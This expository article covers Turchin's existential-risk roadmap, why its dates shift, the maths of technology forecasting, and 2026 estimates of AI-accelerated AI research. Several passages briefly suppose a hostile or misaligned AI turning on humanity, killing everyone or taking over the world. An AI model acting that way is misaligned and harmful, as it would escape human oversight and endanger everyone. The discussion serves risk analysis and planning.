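# Existential-Risk Mitigation Timelines and Why Their Dates Move by Decades

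## Existential-risk plans and Turchin's movable dates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, included disasters that kill everyone, a permanent halt in human development, a future that realises only a narrow and undesirable part of what was possible, and the slow decay of some later civilisation until nothing of value remains. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can pose such risks, but most of those Bostrom listed for this century come from new technology. Later writers have worried mainly about engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and artificial intelligence.

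A mitigation plan is an ordered set of measures for preventing an existential catastrophe or surviving one. These measures include treaties, asteroid searches, food stockpiles, bunkers, and AI systems with benevolent goals. Many authors have proposed one or two of them. When the Moscow-based researcher Alexey Turchin surveyed the field in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), he found only one comprehensive plan, Elon Musk's, which combined safe AI, brain implants and solar energy with a Mars colony as the backup. By then, Turchin had drawn up a much larger plan of his own, with dates.

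Dates cause trouble here partly because "timeline" has two meanings in this field. An AI timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will first reach a stated capability. A mitigation timeline is the schedule of a plan, such as the year by which governments should have signed a treaty or stocked a refuge. A forecast can be wrong whatever anyone intended, so people can keep to a schedule exactly and still fail to prevent a catastrophe if the forecast behind it was off by twenty years.

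When a plan takes its deadline from a forecast, every revision of the forecast changes the plan's schedule too. Colbourn (2026) argues in *AI Risk timelines* that the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) should be the year by which AI with general human-level ability has a 10% chance of existing. Forecasters more often quote the year with a 50% chance. Colbourn put the 10% year at 2026, the year of writing.

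### Five stages, two of them with dates

Turchin published his plan in 2015 on LessWrong, a discussion forum for people interested in rationality and AI, under the title *Roadmap*. He offered 50 dollars for any way of preventing human extinction that the plan did not yet contain. The contest and other appeals on social networks led to 21 additions, chosen from roughly a hundred ideas. The result is a large chart, with alternative plans running from top to bottom and time from left to right.

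Each plan has the same five stages, which Turchin calls "steps". The table lists them with the dates from the 2017 version of the chart, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, and adds two of the plan's branches as the 2018 paper describes them.

| Stage | Content | Date on the map | Branch: international cooperation | Branch: beneficial superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding | Research on the risks, a theory of prevention | None | Models of the risks | Promotion of AI safety |
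| 2. Preparation | Publicity, money, infrastructure | None | Social support | Theory of AI alignment |
| 3. Low-technology defence | Measures that use present technology, such as bans and video surveillance | 2025–2050 | A stronger United Nations, or "super-UN" | Slowing other actors' work on strong AI |
| 4. High-technology defence | Measures that use future technology | 2050–2100 | High-tech shields | Strong AI becomes a global superintelligence |
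| 5. Final state | A near-zero chance of global catastrophe, indefinitely | None | | |

AI alignment is the problem of giving an AI system goals that agree with human ones. The mostly hypothetical "shields" of stage 4 are a worldwide immune system against engineered germs, a "nanoshield" of protective machines against destructive ones, and a system for deflecting asteroids. Turchin warns that they may pose risks themselves, though he expects them to end most of the others.

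The order of the stages is supposed to be firmer than the dates. Turchin writes that preparation cannot succeed without understanding, because nobody can raise money or build infrastructure against a danger that nobody has described. Low-technology defence uses tools that already exist, so it can start as soon as people agree on it, while high-technology defence has to wait for inventions. This order would be the same in any century. The planned dates are movable, meaning that they rest on a guess about how fast technology will develop. When Turchin presented the map in 2015, he warned that its dates "could move by decades depending on the speed of progress and other events".

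The order of the stages is firmer in some places than in others, though. Stage 2 depends on the output of stage 1, but stage 4 does not depend on stage 3 in the same way, since an engineer could in principle build a shield against germs in a world that had never banned anything. Low-technology defence comes earlier on the map only because its tools are available earlier. If the inventions of stage 4 come soon enough, they can arrive before governments finish negotiating bans and surveillance.

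### The picture of the future behind the years

Turchin based his dates on a view of history in which the exponential development of technology is the main driving force and strong AI (roughly, AI with at least human-level general ability) appears around 2050. He took this view largely from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he considered too optimistic and too little concerned with global risks. On the map, 2050 therefore marks both the arrival of strong AI and the shift from low-technology to high-technology defence.

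He named four rival pictures, and each would produce a different calendar.

In hyperbolic models, growth accelerates so sharply that the extrapolated curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which several authors put around 2030. If they are right, stage 4 begins twenty years early. The standard model of economic and political forecasting assumes slow, linear growth and a future much like the present. Turchin thought it quite good for forecasts of five to ten years, but it would delay the shields until far beyond 2050. In a third model, which he associated with the Club of Rome, production, the economy and population fall sharply in the middle of the century, so the technology for stage 4 might never be developed. In the last, which he credited to the essayist Nassim Taleb and the novelist Stanisław Lem, unpredictable events decide the future, so no timeline is very reliable.

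A planner's choice among these pictures of the future affects which measures to fund as well as when they are needed. Turchin holds that an international control system suits short horizons or a stagnating, low-tech future, while AI is better for controlling a future of explosive growth.

The date predicted by one of the hyperbolic models has just passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and projected that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day of the month was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. When the day came, a little over eight billion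 people were alive and many governments were worried about low birth rates. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation had given fairly accurate projections until about 1993. Cohen said von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, had already noted that the population law failed as early as the 1960s, and suggests that the total would still be growing very quickly if computers were counted along with people. But a curve that keeps its shape only when someone changes what it counts is a poor basis for predicting a date. The paper lists von Foerster's 2026 alongside the mathematician Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for the "technological singularity", the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2040, and a model by Alexander Panov in which the interval between technological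 revolutions shrinks by a factor of 2.67 each time. Panov's series originally ended in 2004, give or take fifteen years, but Turchin moved the end to 2024 by adding more recent revolutions. He also cites Andrey Korotayev, who found that such curves converge on 2027 to 2029 and concluded that the old trends would end then and a global slowdown would begin. Even people who accept the curves therefore disagree about whether growth will explode or level off.

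A more basic objection applies to all the smooth pictures, including Turchin's. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk studies, faults a leading approach in the field for an apparent commitment to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along its own path whatever people decide. The charge fits Turchin's calendar better than his list of measures. He treats the arrival of strong AI in 2050 as largely outside human control, yet his stage 3 includes technology bans and attempts to slow rival AI projects. If those worked, 2050 would no longer be the right year for strong AI, because success in one stage moves the date of the next.

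### Plan A, Plan B and the order of retreat

The stages run along one side of the map. The other side is an order of retreat, which Turchin borrowed from nuclear safety engineering: if Plan A fails, operators turn to Plan B. Against nuclear war, Plan A is to prevent it, Plan B is a missile shield, and Plan C is to survive in civil refuges. For existential risks in general, Turchin's Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe and Plan B is to survive it, through sturdier food supplies and infrastructure, refuges on Earth, or colonies in space. Plan C assumes that nobody survives. It would leave information and frozen DNA on the Moon for whatever civilisation comes next, which might use them to revive humans. Below these he files improbable ideas, such as asking extraterrestrials for help, and "bad plans", such as deliberate small catastrophes to stop progress, which would make matters worse. (The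 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also used the name "Plan A", for its July 2026 scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That scenario and Turchin's plan are separate things.)

Prevention comes first because it acts closest to the cause of the danger. If it fails, there may still be time to try survival, but people already sheltering in a bunker can no longer prevent the catastrophe. Turchin puts the probability that some version of Plan A would succeed at 10%, Plan B at 1% and Plan C below 0.01%. Each figure is the chance that the plan would avert the catastrophe if no other plan existed and the catastrophe were otherwise certain. He gives no derivation for the figures, so they are best read as a ranking. Turchin allows that Plan B may have the better chance in certain situations. Several versions of Plan A could go catastrophically wrong, since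 a world government could become a dictatorship and an AI with a mandate to protect humanity could turn on it. A few refuges in old submarines are cheap and add no new danger.

Turchin insists that people must prepare all the lines of defence at once and then activate them one after another, since a refuge started on the day prevention fails would not be ready in time. Plan B is therefore used after Plan A, but its own research, funding and construction run alongside those of Plan A. Both plans must be ready by the date the danger arrives, so when that date moves, the deadline moves for every line of defence.

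### The case for simple measures

Planners have to decide how much to spend on crude protection now and how much on better protection later. Turchin leans towards starting with the crude kind. Simple measures cost less, so somebody is more likely to carry them out, and they take less money from other projects. They also start working sooner, so they protect for longer. The one drawback he gives is that technology may overtake them, because new dangers may appear that they cannot stop or new defences may do the same job better.

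His example is the submarine refuge, a vessel in which a small group could outlast a catastrophe on the surface. He and Brian Green had worked out eight versions, which would cost from one million to a hundred billion dollars and take 5 to 30 years to prepare. If work on all eight had begun in 2020, the quickest would have been ready in 2025 and would have offered twenty-five years of protection before strong AI arrived on the map's schedule. The slowest would have been ready in 2050, just as the arrival of strong AI ended the conditions the refuge was designed for. A more elaborate refuge may offer much better protection once it is ready, but the improvement has to be large enough to make up for the protection lost during the extra years of preparation.

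The argument is strongest for dangers that are always present, such as nuclear war, because a cheap refuge could be needed in any year that it is ready. It is weaker for dangers that appear only with a new technology, because protection has no benefit before the technology exists. The measure has to work when the technology arrives, and a simple one may well be obsolete by then.

### Strong AI in 2030 instead of 2050

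Suppose now that strong AI arrives in 2030 while the rest of the map stays as Turchin drew it. What can move with it?

Starting high-technology defence twenty years earlier means shortening the stages before it, because they cannot begin in the past. Moving the whole calendar by twenty years would put high-technology defence in 2030 to 2080 and low-technology defence in 2005 to 2030, and 2005 was ten years before Turchin published the map. Low-technology defence therefore still starts in 2025 but ends in 2030, so it lasts five years instead of twenty-five.

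Some of the plan's measures could fit into five years. Bans and cameras need no inventions, so a willing government could start on them at once. International control would take longer, because Turchin expects it to develop from joint scientific research to international laws and then to a global authority for risk prevention, with the high-tech shields coming only after that. Faster computer chips would not speed up a treaty. The quickest submarine refuge would still be ready five years before the AI arrives, but the slowest would be twenty years too late.

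If AI arrives earlier, so do the high-technology defences that consist of AI. These include the "AI Nanny", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea for a system that watches over humanity and manages the other global risks. The nanoshield and the immune system against engineered germs depend on other branches of engineering, so they would arrive early only if strong AI sped up those branches too. Strong AI would have to exist before it could do that, and by then the danger from the AI itself would already be present.

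An earlier date for strong AI would disrupt the branch for beneficial superintelligence most. Its first two stages, promotion of AI safety and a theory of alignment, have no dates on the map, but researchers must finish them before anyone builds strong AI. If strong AI arrives twenty years earlier, they have twenty fewer years to develop the theory. Turchin thinks builders would get only one attempt at a world-governing AI, because a hostile one would prevent any successor and might kill everyone.

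The early date removes most of the time for cheap prevention, and Plan B's survival measures would not help much against AI at any date. In the *Roadmap* discussion, Turchin told a commenter that people could build refuges against biological and nuclear disasters, but not against AI or nanotechnology. A Mars colony has a similar weakness, because a hostile AI could reach it over the communication lines.

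Two replies have some merit. The first is that people who know strong AI is coming in 2030 will work harder than people who expect it in 2050, and harder work does shorten some schedules. Turchin notes that the first atomic bomb came only six years after Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. But that was a crash programme to build the dangerous technology, and its speed is weak evidence of how fast governments could have agreed to control it. The second is that strong AI in 2030, if it turned out well, would also bring the safe final state forward. This is true, and it is why some people on the map's AI branch want to hurry, but it makes the whole result depend on a single attempt after five years of preparation.

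If strong AI instead arrives in 2080, bans and surveillance must hold for fifty-five years rather than twenty-five. Meanwhile, dangerous technology gets cheaper and more people can obtain it, a trend that Turchin expects to make prevention steadily harder. Some simple measures will stop working, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has thirty more years in which to happen before any shield exists. But the stages stay in the same order and people have time to replace outdated measures, so the map is much easier to lengthen than to shorten.

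Turchin came to plan around that asymmetry. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (2018), he argued against preparing for the median forecast, the date with even odds on either side, because anyone who does so will be too late half the time. Engineers likewise want to know the earliest date at which a bridge might collapse. He put the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI ten to twenty years ahead. By the 2021 version it had become "before 2030", with a probability of about 10%. His definition had also changed. "Dangerous AI" covers any system able to cause a global catastrophe, for instance by helping people design weapons, even if it doesn't match humans across the board. The 2030 date therefore marks the start of the dangerous period, which is more useful for scheduling defences, and does not directly replace the 2050 on the map.

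### The argument over printing dates at all

Readers questioned the first version's dates within weeks. One commenter on *Roadmap* recommended moving the timeline from the chart to the explanatory text. Turchin replied that he had already partly replaced it with "steps", as suggested by another participant, who had won one of the prizes for the idea. A different commenter advised against using dates at all, arguing that AI could plausibly come much sooner or much later than the map showed, that such an error would massively affect everything else on it, and that precise years would convey a confidence nobody had. Turchin called the point "really important" and asked whether he could use vaguer labels, such as the beginning, middle and second half of the century.

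The commenter was not sure that even wide date ranges would solve the problem, and sketched another scheme that sorts projects by how much has to happen first. The first group is already possible, and the second needs foundations that are within sight. The third can't be worked out in detail until earlier technology or organisation exists, and the fourth is distant and needs large, unpredictable advances. These labels stay accurate whether progress speeds up or slows down.

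A list of dependencies, however, does not show whether there is time for a project, and Turchin needed at least a rough date to judge the suggestions he received. Somebody proposed paying highly intelligent people to have more children, so that more gifted minds would one day work on extinction risks. He replied that this might work if there were two or three hundred years left, but that with ten to fifty it was better to find clever students and pay them.

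The switch to stages stayed partial. The 2017 map has numbered steps, and it still prints 2025–2050 and 2050–2100 beside two of them.

### The map in late 2026

By the printed calendar, the world is now in the second year of low-technology defence and twenty-four years away from strong AI. Few forecasters who follow the subject closely would defend that twenty-four-year wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is narrower than Turchin's strong AI, but such a system could do the research that leads there, and on this forecast the thought experiment's date of 2030 begins to look cautious.

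The balance among the dangers has also shifted. Turchin designed the map to address many risks, of which AI was only one. In a later note on Shovelain and Turchin's 2018 draft about risk under exponentially improving technology, one of the two wrote that AI and warfare with billions of drones now seem to overwhelm the other risks. If so, the refuges and stockpiles against germs and nuclear war, which are the parts of the map that hold up best under an early date, address the smaller part of the problem.

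The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Stage 3 in the AI branch of Turchin's plan consists entirely of such a slowdown, and he allowed twenty-five years for it.

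## How a change in the speed of progress moves a date

Turchin's 2050 and the 2027 of Lifland and colleagues look like very different claims, but both come from the same kind of sum. A forecaster estimates how far a technology still has to go, estimates how fast it is moving, and divides:

remaining time = remaining distance ÷ speed

If the speed of progress halves, the remaining time doubles. Forecasters often measure the remaining distance in doublings, for instance of the computing power that a dollar buys. They measure the speed as a doubling time, the time one doubling takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has either ten doublings to go or two.

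| Doubling time | Years to go, ten doublings left | Years to go, two doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 2 |
| 2 years | 20 | 4 |
| 4 years | 40 | 8 |

A planner who expects each doubling to take two years, when it takes four, will be off by twenty years if ten doublings remain and by four years if two remain. The same mistake about speed shifts the date more when there is further to go. Turchin's warning about shifts of decades follows from this. When he published the map in 2015, its date of 2050 for strong AI was thirty-five years away. Progress at half the speed he assumed would double the remaining time and delay strong AI by thirty-five years, to 2085. Progress at twice that speed would halve the remaining time and bring strong AI forward by only about seventeen years, to around 2032.

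A change in speed affects only the progress still to be made. If progress slows from two years per doubling to four when five of the ten doublings are already done, the delay is ten years instead of the twenty it would have been at the start. Planned dates should therefore move less as they get closer. They often don't, because the number of doublings, of computing power or of anything else, between present systems and strong AI is also a guess.

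### Progress that feeds on itself

So far the speed has been constant. A technology that helps people improve it, as AI now helps AI researchers, speeds itself up. Let x be the level of the technology, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

x′ = g · x^(1+b)

Here x′ is the amount x gains per year, g is the proportional growth rate at the start, and b is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of g · x^b. With b = 0 that rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. With b above zero, growth gets faster as the technology improves. With b below zero it gets slower, as it would if researchers used up the easy discoveries first. The time needed to reach a level X is

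T = (1 − X^(−b)) ÷ (g · b), or ln X ÷ g when b = 0

The table takes g as 10% a year and asks when x reaches 1,000, which is about ten doublings.

| Feedback b | Level after 5 years | Growth rate when x = 10 | Years until x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.61 | 6% a year | 149 |
| 0 | 1.65 | 10% a year | 69 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 32% a year | 19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 100% a year | 10 |

All four technologies start at the same level and speed, but one of them arrives about 140 years after another. Five years of observation would do little to distinguish the first two, because their levels would still differ by only about 2%, less than the error in most measurements of technology. Their arrival dates differ by eighty years. The present speed carries almost no information about b, so forecasters can agree on how fast AI is improving today and still disagree by decades about when it will reach a given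 level.

For positive b, the solution reaches infinity after a finite time, which is twenty years at b = 0.5 and ten at b = 1. This is the hyperbolic growth that produced von Foerster's date of 2026. Some physical or economic limit would stop the growth before infinity, but it would matter for planning only if it took effect early, because at b = 1, x passes 1,000 only about four days before it would reach infinity.

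*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two opposing effects that set the value of b for AI. Better AI makes researchers faster, which raises b. But faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work, which lowers b. Before AI contributed much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more computers. Human staff still grows at roughly the old rate, so according to Cotra, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at a new, higher speed.

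### A forecast with three inputs

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a forecast for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The forecast is simple enough to redo by hand. The forecasters measure progress toward the milestone by how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. A speedup of 1x means AI gives no help, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals.

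The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI now speeds up coding by 2x, that the Automated Coder needs 20x, and that the excess over 1x doubles every 5 months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The other rows below change one or two inputs and count from mid-August 2026.

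| Speed-up now | Speed-up needed | Doubling time | Doublings left | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | early 2030 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
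| 1.04x | 20x | 10 months | 8.9 | 89 | early 2034 |

The doubling time matters most, because doubling it doubles the wait, whatever the other two inputs are. The present speed-up enters through a logarithm, which usually reduces the effect of errors, but not near 1x. Lowering the speed-up from 2x to 1.04x cuts the excess over 1x from 1 to 0.04, a factor of 25, and adds almost two years. The level needed hardly matters, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

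Kokotajlo's most direct evidence for the present speed-up gave conflicting estimates. The lowest came from an experiment by METR, a group that evaluates what AI systems can do, which found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. In February, METR (2026) gave further reasons for caution, including lower pay for participants and unreliable timing of people who ran several AI agents at once. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025, when its participants had taken 19% longer with AI than without.

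At the high end, an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Between the two, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line is worth as much as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions, and assuming that lines have kept their value is a large one, since AI can write wordy code.

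The doubling time, the input that matters most, rests on thinner evidence. Anthropic's staff surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, or one doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened that to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so part of the jump reflected one unusually good model. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and to Eli Lifland, whose impression was that the doubling time is longer. If employees always overstated the excess by the same factor, it would still double at the true rate. A change in who answers would distort the estimate more. The 1.25x was the median among people surveyed because they were the top thirty users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey.

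The project's larger model gives 32x in the middle case. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20x because companies can also use AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

A reader of the August forecast questioned whether any speed-up could show that a company no longer needs its programmers. If people still have to do one-twentieth of the original work, coding can never go more than twenty times faster, however quickly the AI finishes the rest. A 20x speed-up is therefore evidence that little human work remains, but that work could still be essential. The larger model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that eventually covers all of them. If some tasks take much longer to automate than the rest, the excess over 1x will stop doubling on schedule before it reaches 19.

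The larger model also does not assume a constant doubling time. Doublings come faster as the Automated Coder approaches, and the growth of computing power and staff can change. The forecasters tried two other measures of distance in the model, AI company revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and all three measures gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found that somewhat reassuring, but the agreement is modest support because the same people chose the inputs for all three, although they tried not to look at the results while doing so.

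### Turning a pace into a date

Another way to estimate the speed of progress is to compare events with a detailed scenario written earlier. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. By August 2026, the project judged that actual progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

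To get a date from a pace, the forecasters stretch the scenario's calendar from its starting point:

date = start + (date in the scenario − start) ÷ pace

From April 2025 to the start of 2027 is 1.75 years. At 75% of the pace, that becomes 2.33 years, and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. A pace of 90% gives March 2027, 70% gives about October 2027, and 60% gives early 2028. These dates are close together because the scenario puts the milestone so near its start. If the milestone were twenty years after the start, a pace of 75% would delay it by almost seven years.

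The pace is an average over things that moved at very different speeds. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories of prediction first and arrived at about 65% of the scenario's pace. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, which they considered a worse guide. In July 2026, new data raised their preferred figure to about 75%.

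Some of the shortfall comes from a lower starting point rather than slow progress. By early 2026 they had concluded that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought when writing the scenario. Reality therefore started behind the scenario on that measure, and dividing by a pace mistakenly counts that initial gap as slower progress.

The conversion also assumes that the ratio stays fixed, which in the feedback equation means that the world may have a lower g than the scenario but has the same b. Every part of the curve then stretches equally, including the scenario's explosive final year. If the world's b is also lower, the early figures will look only a little behind the scenario and the later ones much further behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo made one correction for a changing ratio. At a constant 65%, the scenario's path from full coding automation to superintelligence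 runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected training compute (the computing power used to build a model) and human staff to grow more slowly than before, and adjusting for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Why late dates have a long tail

Progress is also uneven from year to year, which spreads the possible dates further towards the late side than the early side. Part of the reason is arithmetic. In the example of ten doublings, an expected speed of half a doubling a year gives a wait of twenty years. Progress 50% faster than expected would shorten the wait by about seven years, to 13, while progress 50% slower would lengthen it by twenty years, to 40.

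J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the random part in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the falling cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost moves each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, with no later correction for a good or bad year. They applied the model to historical costs of 53 technologies and tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the early part of a record and comparing the result with the later part. The forecast errors matched the pattern the model predicted.

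Two kinds of error build up in such a forecast. If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past years, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

σ² · (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average speed, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the same mistake repeats every year. The terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. With ten years of data and a twenty-year horizon, the second term is twice the first. Farmer and Lafond also allow successive shocks to be correlated, since good years tend to come in runs, and this makes the errors larger.

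That is the spread in how far the technology has got by a given year. The spread of arrival dates depends on when the random walk first reaches the ten doublings the technology needs. If progress averages half a doubling a year, known exactly, and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of one doubling, the technology has a 10% chance of arriving within about ten and a half years, an even chance of arriving within eighteen, and a 10% chance of taking more than thirty-two. The 80% interval reaches less than eight years before the median and almost fourteen after it. The late side is longer because slow progress leaves more years in which further shocks can delay arrival. Uncertainty about the average speed would lengthen it further.

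The costs of physical technologies are only a partial guide to AI. The random walk has a constant average speed, so it leaves out feedback, which would make the early dates even earlier. But AI forecasts have the same lopsided shape. When a reader asked whether a year of new data would narrow the forecast for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that evidence against short timelines could widen the forecast by spreading the probability over more late years. The forecasters expect computing power and human labour to grow more slowly in those years, so a milestone not reached during the period of fast growth may take much longer to reach.

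### The pace in late 2026

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the broadest regular measure of how fast AI is improving. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024, and the best score has since risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A 30-point gap would take five years to close at the slower rate and just over two at the faster one.

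The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by improvements in software) adds the same number of points to the index. On that assumption, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line, and feedback (a positive b) would bend it upwards. The line changed slope sharply, then was straight from September 2024. The date and size of the acceleration depend on the measure used. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the change in April 2024 and put the acceleration at 90%, while a separate METR measure of task length showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

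On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. That was five points above the previous record, or a little over four months of progress at the recent rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that the score was above the trend and called it "just one data point".

METR had reported a larger change at Anthropic four days earlier. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent and earlier pace on an internal version of the index. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and AI assistance tentatively accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks,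 and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A milestone ten years away at the old speed would be about nine years away with a factor of 1.1 and about three and a half with a factor of 2.9. Outsiders can't narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They followed AI progress full time, yet their estimate of its speed was badly wrong within three months.

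Whether this acceleration will continue depends on its cause. Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace. Training compute, which drives part of overall progress, did not speed up unusually, so software must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, which is 4 to 9 times, or more like 10 after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic employees informally reported about 12x. If gains of this size feed the next round of research, b is well above zero, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

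Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the figure for labour. By Tadepalli's calculation, a company whose researchers were even seven times faster would rather fire 98% of them than give up its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 40%. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would raise overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger and thinks extra compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI help does. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out compute for experiments. Asking researchers what they would give up is better than asking how many times faster they feel, but the OpenAI survey cannot settle what happened at Anthropic.

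In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation without feedback. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning, and have improved along a straight line since. Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025. Each company may have made the same one-time gain at a different date, and nobody credited coding agents with the first one, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. In the equation, g rises once and b stays at zero. One year of faster improvement at Anthropic is consistent with either a one-time gain or feedback, but the two lead to different dates. A technology that needed 69 years at 10% growth would need about 35 if g doubled, and 19 if g stayed at 10% and b were 0.5.

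## Forecasting when advanced AI and other technologies will arrive

A full forecast of when a technology will arrive states what the technology must be able to do, how likely it is to get there by each date, and what the forecaster assumes will happen in the meantime. Naming a single year hides doubts, such as whether Anthropic's acceleration is a one-time gain or a feedback loop.

Changing any of these changes the date. The forecast of 2027 by Lifland and colleagues is for a superhuman AI researcher and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a probability of only 35–65% that AI would pass a higher threshold, being better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, before 2028. The AI Futures Project calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and treats it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term other people use for much weaker systems.

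### One distribution, several dates

When forecasters give a single date, it is usually the most likely year (the mode) or the date with even odds of arrival before or after it (the median). An 80% interval is more informative. It runs from the date with a 10% chance of earlier arrival to the date with a 10% chance of later arrival.

The most likely year, the median year and the end of the 80% interval can be far apart in the same forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (early 2026) gives Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI as an example. Its mode was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo said "four years", almost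 everyone would hear "three to five years".

Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a similar shape but is wider. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038 and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The two medians are eight years apart, but the intervals overlap for more than two decades. Ord suspects that many public disagreements come from people quoting different parts of similar distributions. On Ord's distribution, people worried about catastrophe are right that AI could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative people are also right that ten or twenty years is more likely.

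The intervals are even wider for superintelligence. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

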